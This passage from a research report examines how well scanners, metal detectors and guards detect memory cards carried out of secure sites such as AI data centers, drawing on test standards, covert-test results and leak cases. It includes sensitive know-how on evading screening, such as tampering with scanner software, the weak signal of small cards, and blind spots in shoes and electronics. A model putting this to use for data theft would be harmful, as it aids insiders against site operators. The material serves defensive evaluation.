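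Collections of test images differ just as widely in the share of images that contain a hidden object. *DEF-YOLO* (Bhardwaj, 2025) describes a passive millimeter-wave collection in which 2,846 of 3,309 images (86%) contain one. In a collection of X-ray images, only 8,929 of 1,059,231 (0.8%) contain a prohibited item, which is much closer to the conditions at a checkpoint. A site should ask for the probability of detection and the false alarm rate at the same setting, because neither depends on how many people in the test carried something.

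### Image quality tests for body scanners

Scanners are easier to compare when the image is measured separately from the software. IEEE (2025) published a standard for this, N42.59, with test objects and methods for active millimeter-wave scanners. NIST's *IEEE N42.59 Working Group Received the 2025 IEEE SA Emerging Technology Award* describes it as the first imaging performance standard for such scanners. A photograph in NIST's *Science-Backed Standards Keep You Safer in the Skies* shows one test object, a flat square with holes of different sizes.

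The US Transportation Security Laboratory, which certifies these scanners for detecting contraband, helped develop an image quality test kit. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Photo of the Week* (2026), the laboratory's engineers scan the kit and analyze the raw image data to evaluate configuration changes and monitor image quality over time. A computing site could do the same to check whether its scanner's images had deteriorated since installation.

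Automatic target recognition may fail to raise an alarm for a small object that is clearly visible in the raw data. Microwave Journal describes detecting very small objects, such as thin plastic cards, as a design goal for high-performing systems, but gives no detection rate.

### The Rapiscan Secure 1000

The best-known independent test of a body scanner examined the Rapiscan Secure 1000, an older backscatter X-ray machine that US airports used widely from 2009 to 2013. Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues (2014) describe their study, *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*, as the first independent security evaluation of such a system. The researchers bought a government-surplus machine on eBay and tested it in their laboratory, according to *Security Analysis of a Full-Body X-Ray Scanner*, the Chaos Computer Club's announcement of a talk about the study.

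Mowery and colleagues describe their overall findings as mixed. They concluded that the scanner gave "weak protection against adaptive adversaries", meaning people who study how a machine works and adjust their behavior to it. In the laboratory, the researchers got knives, guns and simulated explosives past it. Patringenaru (2014), in *Researchers Find Security Flaws in Backscatter X-ray Scanners*, reports that they could also change the scanner's software so that the operator saw an "all-clear" image even when the scanner had detected contraband.

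Airports had switched to millimeter-wave scanners by the time the study appeared, but courthouses and prisons still used the Secure 1000, Computerworld reported. The specific weaknesses in the Secure 1000 came from how X-rays scatter off a body and objects on it, so they do not carry over to the newer machines.

The study's approach still applies to employee screening. Certification tests normally use agreed objects in agreed positions, so they are a poor measure of how well a scanner works against someone who prepares for that particular machine. Employees have more opportunity to prepare than airline passengers, because they go through the same scanner hundreds of times a year and notice what sets it off. Microwave Journal calls attempts to fool the recognition software a growing concern for the designers of current scanners.

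The finding about the software may matter even more now. Operators of backscatter machines saw an image, but a guard who sees only "OK" or a marked spot on an outline cannot tell that someone has tampered with the scanner. A data center should therefore control access to the scanner's software as carefully as access to its own servers, and check regularly that known test objects still cause an alarm.

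### What a wire test implies for a card

Standard tests of baggage X-ray machines also measure image quality. The main one is ASTM F792, which dates from the 1980s. According to NIST, the 2017 revision was the first major one in more than 15 years and replaced a single test object with three, for different situations. Glover (2015) says such tests measure how well a machine shows thin organic material, how well it penetrates dense material, and its spatial resolution. He also describes a trend toward scoring the images by algorithm. This removes a source of bias, because someone who knows where a faint line should be tends to see it.

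Buyers often compare machines by the thinnest wire visible in the image, which also gives a rough prediction for memory cards. A copper wire 0.1 mm thick, about 38 on the American wire gauge, removes 13% of the X-rays passing through its center at 60 keV. If each pixel covers 1 mm, the wire fills only part of the pixel and darkens it by about 1.1%. By the earlier estimates, a whole microSD card removes 11% of the X-rays and a bare memory chip 0.7%.

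A machine that can barely show this wire should show a microSD card lying alone in a tray very clearly, because the card's contrast is ten times greater. The bare chip is borderline. It has less contrast than the wire, but it covers about 165 pixels, which helps distinguish it from random noise. Overall, the chip should be slightly harder to detect than a 10 cm length of the wire. People also notice a straight line more easily than a faint patch.

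This comparison assumes an empty tray. In a packed bag or a laptop, the surrounding objects limit what an operator can find, and a wire test doesn't measure their effect. The penetration test is closer to these conditions because it measures what remains visible behind dense material, but it uses a uniform block of metal, which is much simpler than a circuit board.

### The operator's decision

A screener or software has to decide whether a faint rectangle in an X-ray image justifies opening a bag. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

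Suppose an operator gives every bag a suspicion score and opens those that score above a chosen threshold. Scores average 0 for bags without a card and 2 for bags with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

| Situation | Threshold | Cards found | Bags without a card opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious operator | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Operator who rarely finds a card | 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| The same operator, more cluttered bags | 2 | 16% | 2.3% |

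If one bag in 1,000 contains a card, the cautious operator opens about 160 of every 1,000 bags screened and nearly always finds nothing. The operator may naturally become less suspicious after that, especially with a queue waiting. NIST notes that opening a bag takes a great deal of time and money. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 avoids most of these searches, but the operator then misses half of the cards.

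Clutter makes the images of bags with and without cards more alike. The last row of the table shows the result if clutter halves the difference between the two averages. The operator then finds only 16% of the cards but opens as many bags as before, so nobody could tell from the number of bags opened that detection had become worse.

A second view from a different angle gives the operator another chance to see the card. If the two views were independent and each revealed half of the cards, together they would reveal 75%, and unnecessary openings would rise from 2.3% to 4.5%. Real views are not independent, because an object that surrounds the card hides it from both angles. The gain would therefore be smaller for a card inside a laptop than for one in a loosely packed bag.

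Training should increase the difference between the two averages if it uses the right objects. Airport screeners learn to find weapons and explosives, and should ignore permitted items such as memory cards. An experienced airport screener may need to unlearn this habit before working at a data center. Many baggage machines can insert stored images of threats into the images of real bags, which keeps operators in practice and measures how many threats they catch. A site could use this feature with its own X-ray images of memory cards, so that operators would see a card every hour or two instead of once in several months.

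### Automatic detection and tomography

Detection software also depends on the images it was trained on. *X-ray illicit object detection using hybrid CNN-transformer neural network architectures* (2025) compares such software on several collections of 2D X-ray images. One of them, HiXray, contains scans from an international airport, labeled by airport security staff. Its eight classes include laptops, tablets, phones and two types of portable charger, so it covers electronics better than most collections, but it has no class for memory cards or USB sticks.

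Some of the passengers' bags almost certainly contained memory cards and USB sticks, but nobody labeled them, so training treats them as background. Software trained this way may have learned to ignore the objects that a computing site wants to find, so a vendor would have to label them and retrain it.

The usual scoring method also needs changing for such small objects. These benchmarks commonly count a detection as correct if the software's box overlaps the true box by at least 50%, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. An error of 3 mm makes no difference for a laptop. For a microSD card lying flat, a box that is 3 mm off in both directions has an overlap of only 41%, so the benchmark would count it as a miss, even though a guard could easily find the card from that box. A test for storage media should measure only whether the software directed the guard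 to the right part of the bag.

NIST has helped develop a separate image quality standard for computed tomography. Its test objects are used to check for false streaks, errors in the measured atomic number and excessive noise, all of which matter for something as thin as a memory card. A machine that does well on these tests is more likely to show a card, but the results cannot be converted into a probability of detection.

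A fair comparison of tomography and flat X-ray images would use the same bags for both, with different operators judging each type of image so that nobody saw the same bag twice. It should report results separately for loose cards and cards inside electronics, since tomography would probably help mainly with the loose ones.

### Why results for weapons do not carry over

A body scanner that finds 95% of knives may not find 95% of memory cards, because the two differ in several ways that affect detection. For example, a blade 10 cm long and 2 cm wide covers about twelve times the area of a microSD card. The scanner can miss part of the blade and still recognize it, but missing the same area of a card could remove the card from the image completely.

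*Open vocabulary detection for concealed object detection in AMMW image* (Jiang, Li and Zhao, 2025) states that existing detection software for millimeter-wave images can find only the categories in its training data and fails on new ones. If this applies to the scanner that a site has bought, its results for knives and phones are a poor guide to how well it finds memory cards, even when the images are good. The paper aims to develop detectors that can handle unfamiliar categories, which would be useful to a computing site looking for objects that airport scanners aren't trained to find.

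Explosives are an even worse comparison for memory cards, because software that searches bags for explosives can use density and atomic number, and can ignore any quantity too small to be dangerous. Making the software ignore anything as small as a microSD card would be a reasonable way to reduce false alarms in an airport.

Tuning a scanner for weapons can therefore make it less sensitive to cards while improving every published result. A new software version that ignores more buttons and clothing folds will have a lower false alarm rate and detect as many guns as before, but it may find fewer cards, so a site should repeat its own tests after each update.

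### A fair test with storage media

A fair test would use the objects that the site wants to find: plastic microSD and SD cards, USB sticks and bare memory chips. It should report each type separately, because a high detection rate for USB sticks could hide a low one for cards. It should also give separate results for each general area where people might carry them, because a body scanner that performs well on the torso may not examine shoes at all. PNNL, a US national laboratory, has developed a scanner with a separate unit for footwear, with funding from the Department of Homeland Security.

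The volunteers should differ in height, build and clothing, with some in winter clothes, and none of them should have appeared in the software's training data. The number of people matters more than the number of scans, because scans of the same person tend to give similar results. Suppose 20 volunteers without cards each go through the scanner 30 times, and the correlation between results for the same person is 0.2. The 600 scans then give only as much information as about 88 independent scans. If the measured false alarm rate is 5%, the margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points. If the 600 scans instead come from 100 volunteers, six each, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points.

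The guards and operators should not know who is carrying a card. Quality Digest reports that researchers who compared two image quality standards for cargo X-ray systems recommended adding blind tests to both, to make the results more objective. Blind tests are even more necessary when the result depends on a guard's judgment, as in a baggage search or pat-down.

Blind tests also have to keep cards rare, or the guards will be more alert than usual. If one person in 50 carries a card, 100 trials with cards require 5,000 passes. A site with 1,000 exits a day could do this in a week of normal operation by giving cards to 20 randomly chosen volunteers a day. Cards would still be far more common than in real life, so the measured detection rate would probably be somewhat too high.

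The 4,900 passes without a card in the same week would give the false alarm rate. The site should measure both rates at the same settings and with the same divestment rules. It should also record the outcome of each secondary search, because an alarm is useful only if the guard finds the card. If the scanner alarms for 80% of cards and the guards find 70% of those, the checkpoint stops 56% of cards.

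Finally, the site should have a small team that knows the equipment try to get cards past it, and should report those results separately from those of the random trials. The random trials estimate how well the checkpoint catches forgotten cards and unprepared thieves. The team's trials test how well it catches people who know the equipment, which is the problem the Secure 1000 study exposed. The team's results should stay confidential because they would be most useful to the people the checkpoint is meant to stop.

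## Field records of missed objects, false alarms and seizures

US government inspectors regularly send people who know the equipment through checkpoints with forbidden objects. Most of the results are secret, but the published detection rates are far below those required for certification. The tests show how well machines, guards and procedures work together. None of them used small storage media, so any conclusion about memory cards is an inference.

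### Covert tests at US airports

In 2015, undercover agents from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested US airport screening, which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that the agents got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 tests. The figure came from officials who knew the contents of the inspector general's report. The official summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (DHS OIG, 2015), withholds the number of tests and the results. Fishel and colleagues mention dozens of airports, while The Washington Times (2015) reported eight.

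Three detections in 70 tests is a rate of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 12% if the tests were independent. This rate applies to unusually well-prepared opponents. In 2013, the head of the TSA told Congress that the testers knew the agency's procedures exactly, and called them "super terrorists". A passenger who had forgotten they were carrying a knife would probably have had a much higher chance of being stopped.

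The result also combines the failures of machines and people. All of TSA's body scanners used automatic target recognition by then, but nobody has published how often they marked the right spot. In one test, an agent set off a metal detector, but the screener who then patted the agent down missed the fake explosive taped to the agent's back. The inspector general's testimony to Congress, DHS OIG (2015), treats a checkpoint as a single system of technology, personnel and procedures. Inspector General Roth said covert tests in 2011 had already found significant weaknesses with the previous generation of scanners.

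Two years later, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reported that checkpoints had failed more than half of a new round of tests. The article's source called the result an improvement and, when asked whether the failure rate was 80%, replied, "You are in the ballpark." DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) confirms weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures, but gives no numbers. A drop from 96% to 80% could be due to chance if the inspectors ran only ten tests, but this is very unlikely if they ran 70 again.

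The latest round led to a final report in November 2025, which remains classified. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, which is responsible for the scanners. No failure rate has become public.

| Tests | Trials | Missed | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airports, 2015 | 70 | 67 (96%) | mock explosives, banned weapons |
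| US airports, 2017 | secret | more than half, perhaps about 80% | secret |
| US airports, 2025 | secret | secret | simulated weapons or explosives |
| Federal buildings, reported 2025 | 27 | 13 (48%) | baton, pepper spray or multi-tool, in a bag |
| Federal buildings, 2020–2023 | nearly 500 | about half | prohibited items |
| Veterans' medical facilities, reported 2026 | 30 | 30 (100%) | multi-tool with a blade |

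### Guards who miss a knife

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sent investigators into federal buildings with a prohibited item in a bag. According to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 32% to 71%. The agency that oversees these guards had run nearly 500 tests of its own from 2020 to 2023, and GAO found that guards had missed the items in about half of those too. With that many tests, the uncertainty from chance is about 4 percentage points either way.

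These objects are much easier to see in an X-ray image than a memory card is. Five millimeters of steel removes about three quarters of an X-ray beam at 100 keV and nearly all of it at 60 keV, whereas a whole microSD card removes 5% to 11%. If the guards had an X-ray machine and still missed a multi-tool, poor image contrast was probably not the reason, and a computing site that bought a better machine could still have the same problem.

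GAO also found that these test records often did not give a specific cause that the agency could act on. Sites should also record in their own tests whether the guard noticed the alarm, because an ignored alarm and a poor search need different remedies.

Government Executive (2026) reported that staff at all 30 veterans' medical facilities tested failed to detect a multi-tool with a prohibited blade. Only two of the facilities had metal detectors. One was not in use, and the other sounded an alarm that officers did not act on. The 100% failure rate is therefore almost no evidence of how well metal detectors work, since the only one in use detected the tool. Investigators also got into nonpublic areas at 8 of 16 facilities, and checkpoint screening cannot detect a card if the person carrying it bypasses the checkpoint.

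### The German figure of 54%

The most widely quoted false alarm rate for body scanners comes from Hamburg Airport, where the German government tested two L-3 ProVision ATD machines from September 2010 to July 2011. These were early millimeter-wave scanners with automatic target recognition. ProPublica's *Sweating Bullets* reports that they screened 809,000 passengers.

The primary source is a government answer to members of parliament, Deutscher Bundestag's *Erfolgloser Feldtest mit Körperscannern in Hamburg* (2011), whose title means "Unsuccessful field test of body scanners in Hamburg". The question itself, from Korte, Jelpke and colleagues (2011), quoted figures from the magazine *Focus*, and the government confirmed them:

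| Result of the scan | Share of screenings |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary alarm | 49% |
| Alarm with no identifiable cause | 5% |
| Justified alarm | 15% |
| No alarm | 31% |

The first two rows add up to 54%. A ministry spokesperson broke this total down further for ProPublica: sweat, buttons and folds in clothing caused alarms for 39% of all passengers, movement during the scan for 10%, and unknown causes for 5%. The government's answer gives the 5% as a share of alarms, but the table adds up to 100% only if it is a share of screenings.

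The 54% is a share of all passengers, including the 15% who did have something on them. Among those who had nothing, about 64% (54/85) set off an alarm. The false alarm rate would be higher for a site looking only for storage media, because alarms for harmless things such as forgotten coins, which counted as justified in Hamburg, would count as false. Nearly all of the 69% of passengers who set off the scanner would then be false alarms.

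The government and an L-3 executive disagreed about the cause of the high alarm rate. The government blamed the software and the demanding detection requirements, and noted that new software had reduced the rate by about 5 percentage points. The executive blamed staff for not making sure that passengers took off belts, boots and heavy sweaters and stood correctly. The ministry rejected this and presented the leaflet that had given passengers these instructions.

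The trial did not measure how often the scanners missed something. According to Korte and colleagues, staff did not recheck the 31% of passengers who caused no alarm. The trial's statistics could therefore have been the same even if the scanners had missed every memory card that passed through them.

### Why the British figure is so much lower

The British figure of about 5% is for backscatter X-ray scanners, a different technology. ProPublica attributes it to a Manchester Airport spokesman, who said that 13 machines had screened more than 2.5 million people with a false alarm rate below 5%. ProPublica also calls this a British study but cites no published report, so the spokesman's statement is the only source it gives for the figure.

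The Manchester rate includes people who had left items such as keys in their pockets, so the comparable Hamburg figure is 69% rather than 54%. This makes the difference between the two trials even larger. Part of the difference is because sweat affects X-rays much less, and settings and staff instructions may explain more of it.

The Manchester figure comes without a detection rate, so a high threshold may explain it. The Secure 1000, which Mowery and colleagues defeated in their laboratory, was also a backscatter machine.

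ProPublica collected results from several other trials:

| Trial | Scanner and who judged the scan | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle-Tacoma, 1996 | early millimeter-wave, people | 31% |
| The same images, 2000 | early software, high sensitivity | 38.5% |
| The same images, 2000 | early software, low sensitivity | 17% |
| Paris, 2010 | millimeter-wave, people and software | secret, but higher with software |
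| Hamburg, 2010–2011 | L-3 millimeter-wave, software | 54% |
| Rome and Milan, ended 2011 | L-3 millimeter-wave, software | 23% |
| Manchester, 2011 or earlier | backscatter X-ray | under 5%, including forgotten items |

The experiment in 2000 is the most informative because it changed only the software's sensitivity. Lowering the sensitivity cut the false alarm rate by more than half on the same images. L-3 likewise attributed the differences between countries to what each had set its scanners to detect and ignore.

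### What operators publish about newer scanners

By late 2017, German airports had 213 body scanners in use, mostly newer models. Members of parliament asked for the average error rate of one model, the Rohde & Schwarz QPS200. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Betrieb von Körperscannern auf deutschen Flughäfen* (2017), the government gave no figure but replied that the alarm rate depended mainly on whether passengers had taken off everything relevant and stood still. It also said that the QPS200 scanned faster than earlier models and had clearly reduced the number of full follow-up searches.

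Fewer full searches do not necessarily mean fewer alarms, because a guard can resolve an alarm by checking only the marked spot. The members of parliament cited press reports of error rates of 70% to 100% for the first generation and about 50% for the second. Another parliamentary question, kleineAnfragen's *Qualität der Personenkontrolle auf Flughäfen*, puts the alarm rate at still over 50%. These figures come from the questioners, and the government did not confirm them. The 70% to 100% range may also include correct alarms as well as false ones, since its lower end is close to Hamburg's total alarm rate of 69%.

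US data are no better. In 2014, GAO recommended that TSA collect the outcomes of secondary searches, which would have shown how often its scanners gave false alarms in service. GAO (2014) now lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented. A DHS OIG (2020) audit found that TSA checked whether its scanners were available for use but did not monitor their probability of detection or throughput.

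In a poll that ProPublica commissioned in 2011, about 11% of the 367 people who reported going through a scanner in the previous six months said they had received a pat-down despite having nothing on them. The poll covered both millimeter-wave and backscatter machines and relied on respondents' memories, so it is weak evidence even for the scanners of that time.

Developers also have difficulty improving airport scanner software because they could not learn from real false alarms after a public outcry over privacy led the manufacturers' airport machines to stop saving images or scan data. A computing site scans the same few hundred or thousand people every day. If local law and its staff allowed it to keep the data, it could identify which alarms recur with a particular uniform or pair of trousers. However, software trained to ignore those alarms might also miss cards in the same parts of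 that clothing.

### Body scanners in prisons

Prisons use transmission X-ray body scanners to find drugs, phones and weapons inside people's bodies and under their clothes. England and Wales began installing them widely in men's prisons in 2020, and the Ministry of Justice credits them with stopping tens of thousands of smuggling attempts.

That total shows heavy use, but it does not give a detection rate. When a scan looks clear, anything the operator missed goes unrecorded. A suspicious scan is also not a confirmed find, because staff cannot simply search inside someone's body. If no object turns up, the operator may have misread the scan, or the person may have got rid of the object later.

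Few public evaluations count the small objects these scanners missed. Totals that combine phones and drug packages with much smaller items are a poor guide to how well scanners find memory cards, because most of the finds are larger objects. Of the things prisons look for, SIM cards are the closest match. A micro-SIM measures 15 × 12 × 0.76 mm, almost the size of a microSD card, and contains less silicon. A scanner that reliably showed SIM cards inside the body should therefore also show microSD cards. A prison could test its scanner by placing SIM cards in a dummy that absorbs X-rays like a human torso and scanning it at the dose used for prisoners.

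### Four classes of concealment

Where a person carries an object affects which machines can sense it. The table divides concealment into four classes and describes what each machine can do in principle. "Yes" means the object can affect the signal or image, not that an alarm is likely.

| Machine | Under clothing | In shoes | Inside the body or implanted | Inside a permitted object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
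| Walk-through metal detector | yes, if it contains metal | yes, if it contains metal | yes, if it contains metal | only if the object itself has little metal |
| Handheld metal detector | yes, if it contains metal | yes, if the guard checks the shoes | yes, but weaker with depth | only if the object itself has little metal |
| Ferromagnetic detector | only magnetic metal | only magnetic metal | only magnetic metal | only if the object itself has little magnetic metal |
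| Millimeter-wave scanner | yes | usually not, without a separate shoe scanner | no | not through metal |
| Transmission X-ray body scanner | yes | yes, if the image includes the feet | yes | yes, but the object may hide it |
| Baggage X-ray machine | no | yes, once the shoes are off | no | yes, but it may look like part of the object |

Many of these entries are much weaker for storage media than they look, especially for bare memory chips. The transmission scanner has the widest reach, but the yearly dose limit restricts its use on staff.

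In July 2025, TSA stopped asking most travelers to take off their shoes. WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026) reports that the classified audit found the scanners unable to screen shoes effectively. A press release from Senator Tammy Duckworth, published by Capitol Releases, attributes the problem only to "certain" scanners. A site with millimeter-wave scanners should not assume that they cover the feet. It can send shoes through the baggage machine or use a separate footwear scanner, but either option takes more time per person.

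Millimeter waves stop within the skin, so finding an object inside the body requires a metal detector or a transmission X-ray. Medical implants make metal detectors less useful. One traveler with two knee replacements told ProPublica that she always set off the metal detector. If an employee's implant sets off the alarm every day, the guard can't use the alarm to tell whether that employee is carrying a card. The site could compare the signal with the employee's usual one, but walking differently may change it by more than a card would.

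Memory cards inside permitted electronics are the hardest to find by detection alone, because they look like part of the device. A site can reduce the problem by allowing fewer devices in, for example by having staff leave phones and laptops outside.

### Seizures at borders

Customs officers have caught many people with computer chips on their bodies, particularly at the crossings into mainland China. In November 2022, officers at Gongbei, on the border with Macau, stopped a woman with 202 processors and nine phones under her clothing. They became suspicious because her appearance did not fit her account of being pregnant. In 2024, Chinese customs reported catching a traveler with 350 Nintendo Switch game cards under her clothes after an officer noticed that her figure looked unusual.

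The second case involved real storage media, since each game card contains a memory chip in a plastic case a few centimeters long. But the 350 cards together took up about 0.7 liters, some 4,000 times the volume of a microSD card, and that bulk gave the officer a clue. Smugglers who sell hardware earn more by carrying more of it, whereas someone stealing data may need only one card. These seizures are therefore good evidence that alert officers notice bulky loads, but very weak evidence that a checkpoint would find one card.

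### Data carried out of secure sites

Two well-known leaks from US intelligence sites involved memory cards. Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor in Hawaii, writes in his memoir *Permanent Record* (2019) that he took documents out on small SD cards and that such cards would basically never set off a metal detector. This is his own account, not a measurement, but it agrees with the estimates of how weak a card's signal is. The public learned of the leak in June 2013, when newspapers published the documents and Snowden identified himself.

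Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, told a court-martial in 2013 that she had first copied military reports onto a rewritable disc. She later transferred them to an SD card and took it to the US while on leave. The authorities found out in 2010 from someone she had confided in online, and investigators later found an SD card with the reports at a relative's home. She had carried the reports out of the secure workplace on the disc, which was 12 cm across, so better detection of memory cards there would not have stopped her.

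Exit detectors did not lead to the discovery in either case. Exit screening might have stopped other thefts without any publicity, so these two cases do not show that it is useless. They show that data can leave a secure site long before anyone uninvolved in the theft finds out, and that a site cannot rely on later discovery to measure its losses.

### Carriers who leave no record

Seizure counts can be used to estimate how many carriers got through only if the detection rate is known from another source. If a checkpoint catches a share p of carriers, it misses an average of (1 − p)/p for each one it catches. Ten seizures would imply two or three missed carriers at a detection rate of 80%, but 190 at 5%.

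Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If seizures double after a site installs a new scanner, the scanner may be better, more people may be carrying cards, or guards may be searching more carefully because they know managers are watching the results. Only regular blind tests with cards can tell these explanations apart. Without them, a year with no seizures could mean that nobody carried a card or that the checkpoint missed every card.

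## What data center operators require and what vendors claim

Seizure records cannot show how well a checkpoint finds memory cards, but an operator can state what its machines must find. Microsoft, Google and Amazon publicly describe their screening, though none of the descriptions below includes a detection threshold, a test object or a false alarm rate.

### What operators say they do

Microsoft gives the most specific account. Anyone entering the data center floor needs prior approval and goes through full-body metal detection screening, both on entering and on leaving. Only approved devices are allowed on the floor, which Microsoft says reduces the risk of unauthorized data entering or leaving. Cameras cover the front and back of every server rack, and people pass a final checkpoint before leaving the building.

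Microsoft does not say whether the screening uses a portal, a wand or both, or how small an object it has to find. The description would fit a portal set to detect handguns or one that responds to a single coin. The statement is good evidence that Microsoft screens people in both directions, but offers almost no evidence that the screening finds memory cards. A metal detector also can't check approved devices for hidden cards, because the devices contain far more metal than a card, and Microsoft doesn't mention X-raying or opening them.

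Google, in a description last updated in June 2024, lists metal detection among the protections for its data center floors. It also keeps some servers in buildings run by other companies, where it operates its own metal detectors independently of the building's security. The description does not specify whether Google screens people on entry, on exit or both. ServeTheHome's *The 6 Layers of Google GCP Data Center Security*, an account of a Google video tour, reports metal detectors at the exit from the floor, meant to stop people from taking hardware. But a hard drive can contain hundreds of grams of metal, so a detector that reliably detects drives could still miss every memory card.

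Amazon's current wording is vaguer. *Data Center Controls*, from its cloud division AWS, says that guards at building entrances use "surveillance, detection systems, and other electronic means". An AWS blog post mentions threat detection technology and an in-depth screening process but explains neither. AWS says that outside auditors may test its media disposal and electronic access controls but does not mention audits of screening machines.

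Older press accounts are more specific. Fortune (2015) described Amazon server rooms behind three physical barriers with card readers, cameras and metal detectors, and eWEEK (2016) listed metal detectors among Google's security measures. ServeTheHome had heard from industry sources that Amazon's setup was similar to Google's. Amazon may well still use metal detectors, though its current statements do not mention them.

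Operators have a good reason to keep thresholds secret, since a thief could use a published threshold to work out what the machine misses. They may therefore have strict requirements that they don't publish. But a customer who reads "metal detection" in a security description cannot tell how strict the requirement is, and would need to see test results under a confidentiality agreement.

### Controls that do not depend on finding the card

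Some of the operators' other measures matter more for memory cards than their metal detectors do. A second Google document, from May 2024, covers attackers who already have legitimate access to the data center floor. Google removes or disables exposed ports on its machines, locks down the remaining ones in firmware, and encrypts stored data. Some racks have locked enclosures with alarms. If a rack door alarm goes off at the same time as a signal that someone has opened a machine, the system can wipe sensitive data and cut the rack off from the network.

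These measures make it harder to put data on a card in the first place. Google goes further, claiming that an attacker with physical access to a machine "can't extract any data". AWS says its servers can warn employees of attempts to remove data, and that a breached server shuts down automatically.

According to *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020), Google tracks every hard drive from acquisition to destruction with barcodes and asset tags. If someone took a drive out past a metal detector, the next inventory should still show it was missing. But an employee's own memory card has no asset tag, so an inventory would not reveal that it had been in the building. Encryption at rest also doesn't protect data that someone copies after the system has decrypted it.

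### The US Energy Department's rules

The US Energy Department, whose sites include the nuclear weapons laboratories, publishes much more detailed rules than the cloud companies do. Its *Physical Protection Program* (2021) bans people from bringing portable electronic devices that can record or transmit data into secure areas without prior written approval. It calls these devices controlled articles and does not mention memory cards, though its wording seems broad enough to cover them.

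Areas that hold larger quantities of nuclear material must have inspection equipment such as metal detectors and may add X-ray machines. Guards must inspect people entering and leaving these areas. In areas that protect only classified matter, local security officials decide whether to screen people at all. An area full of classified computers could therefore comply with the order's screening rules without a metal detector.

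Where a site does use screening machines, the order requires them to be able to detect controlled articles as well as weapons. But the standard test objects for metal detectors are three small handguns, weighing about 129, 200 and 343 g, or the objects in NIJ Standard 0601.02. Even the lightest gun contains roughly 5,000 times as much metal as the 25 mg copper disc that represented a memory card in the earlier estimates, so a detector could pass this test without being able to detect a card.

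The X-ray requirement is closer to what a computing site needs. Any X-ray machine a site uses must produce a "discernible image" of the prohibited or controlled article and comply with the ASTM F792 image quality standard. A microSD card should be discernible when it is alone in a tray, but may not be when it is inside a laptop.

The order does set numerical requirements for other sensors. The detection system around a protected area must have a 90% probability, at 95% confidence, of detecting a person who walks, crawls, jumps, runs or rolls across it, and the site must confirm this every year. Each outdoor sensor may give at most one false alarm per 24 hours. For nuclear material, the detection threshold must suit the type, form and quantity of material in the area. An equivalent rule for data would specify a memory card as the test object, a minimum detection probability and a maximum false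 alarm rate.

Los Alamos National Laboratory has incorporated the order into its *Engineering Standards Manual* (2026). The manual's section on protection systems sets no detection threshold, but it requires approval before anyone buys a metal detector or X-ray machine, and performance testing before the laboratory certifies a security system.

### Draft standards for AI data centers

Security Level 5 (SL5) is a proposed level of protection for AI systems against the most capable state attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March, sets rules for "Red Zones", where people may process or store protected information. Every entrance to a Red Zone must have a vestibule with interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person slipping through. Two authorized people must be present at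 all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs a continuous escort.

The draft's physical-protection controls do not include a body scanner or a threshold for carried media, although a vestibule would be a good place for a scanner because it can hold one person still between two locked doors. The appendix of open questions covers topics such as radio shielding and whether operators can credibly certify their own buildings, but not personal screening. The two-person rule may help more than a metal detector would, since a colleague could notice someone plugging in a card.

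Despite these gaps, an SL5 site may still have to control memory cards. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and it adds to NIST's general catalog of security controls rather than replacing it. Thiergart and colleagues also base their buildings on ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence. The Energy Department relies on the related technical standards to control electronic devices in such rooms.

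The draft also includes a physical limit on network bandwidth, which is meant to stop anyone from sending model weights out of the most protected systems. If the limit works, carrying the weights out on storage media becomes relatively more attractive to a thief. Legitimate transfers that exceed the limit must travel on encrypted physical media, so guards would have to distinguish authorized media from unauthorized media, which a detector cannot do.

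*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft numbered SP 800-239, covers the computing environment and explicitly leaves the site perimeter, the building and the personnel to a related initiative. Public comments on the draft closed in September. An operator looking for a screening requirement will have to wait for that initiative or write its own.

### What vendors say their machines find

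Vendors come closer than operators to naming the objects to be detected. Rohde & Schwarz's *Data center security* advertises the QPS201, a millimeter-wave scanner, with custom software for data centers. CEIA's *SMD 600 Plus MI2 Metal Detector* describes a portal that combines an ordinary metal detector with a magnetic sensor for phones. Mission Critical Magazine carries an undated notice for the Proscreen 500, a ferromagnetic detector from Metrasens. Security Magazine's *Walk-Through Metal Detector Detects Small Items* (2011) presents Rapiscan's Metor 6S portal. The newest product is Orion DataGuard, an automated screening room described in Milburn's *Orion DataGuard enhances security for hyperscale data centres* (2026).

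The table lists the vendors' claims, not measured results. None of the five product descriptions mentions microSD cards or gives a detection or false alarm rate.

| Product | Technology | Electronics named | Outside standard cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPS201 | millimeter waves | USB sticks, SD cards | none for storage media |
| SMD 600 Plus MI2 | metal detector and magnetic sensor | phones, smartwatches, some earbuds | NIJ 0601.02, for the weapons part |
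| Proscreen 500 | ferromagnetic detector | USB flash drives, phones | none |
| Metor 6S | metal detector | microprocessor and memory chips | NIJ 0601.02 |
| Orion DataGuard | automated room with partners' equipment | "digital media" | none |

**Rohde & Schwarz** makes the most relevant claim, because it says it trained the software on the objects data center operators want to find. The company also recommends screening people at the server room's entrance and exit.

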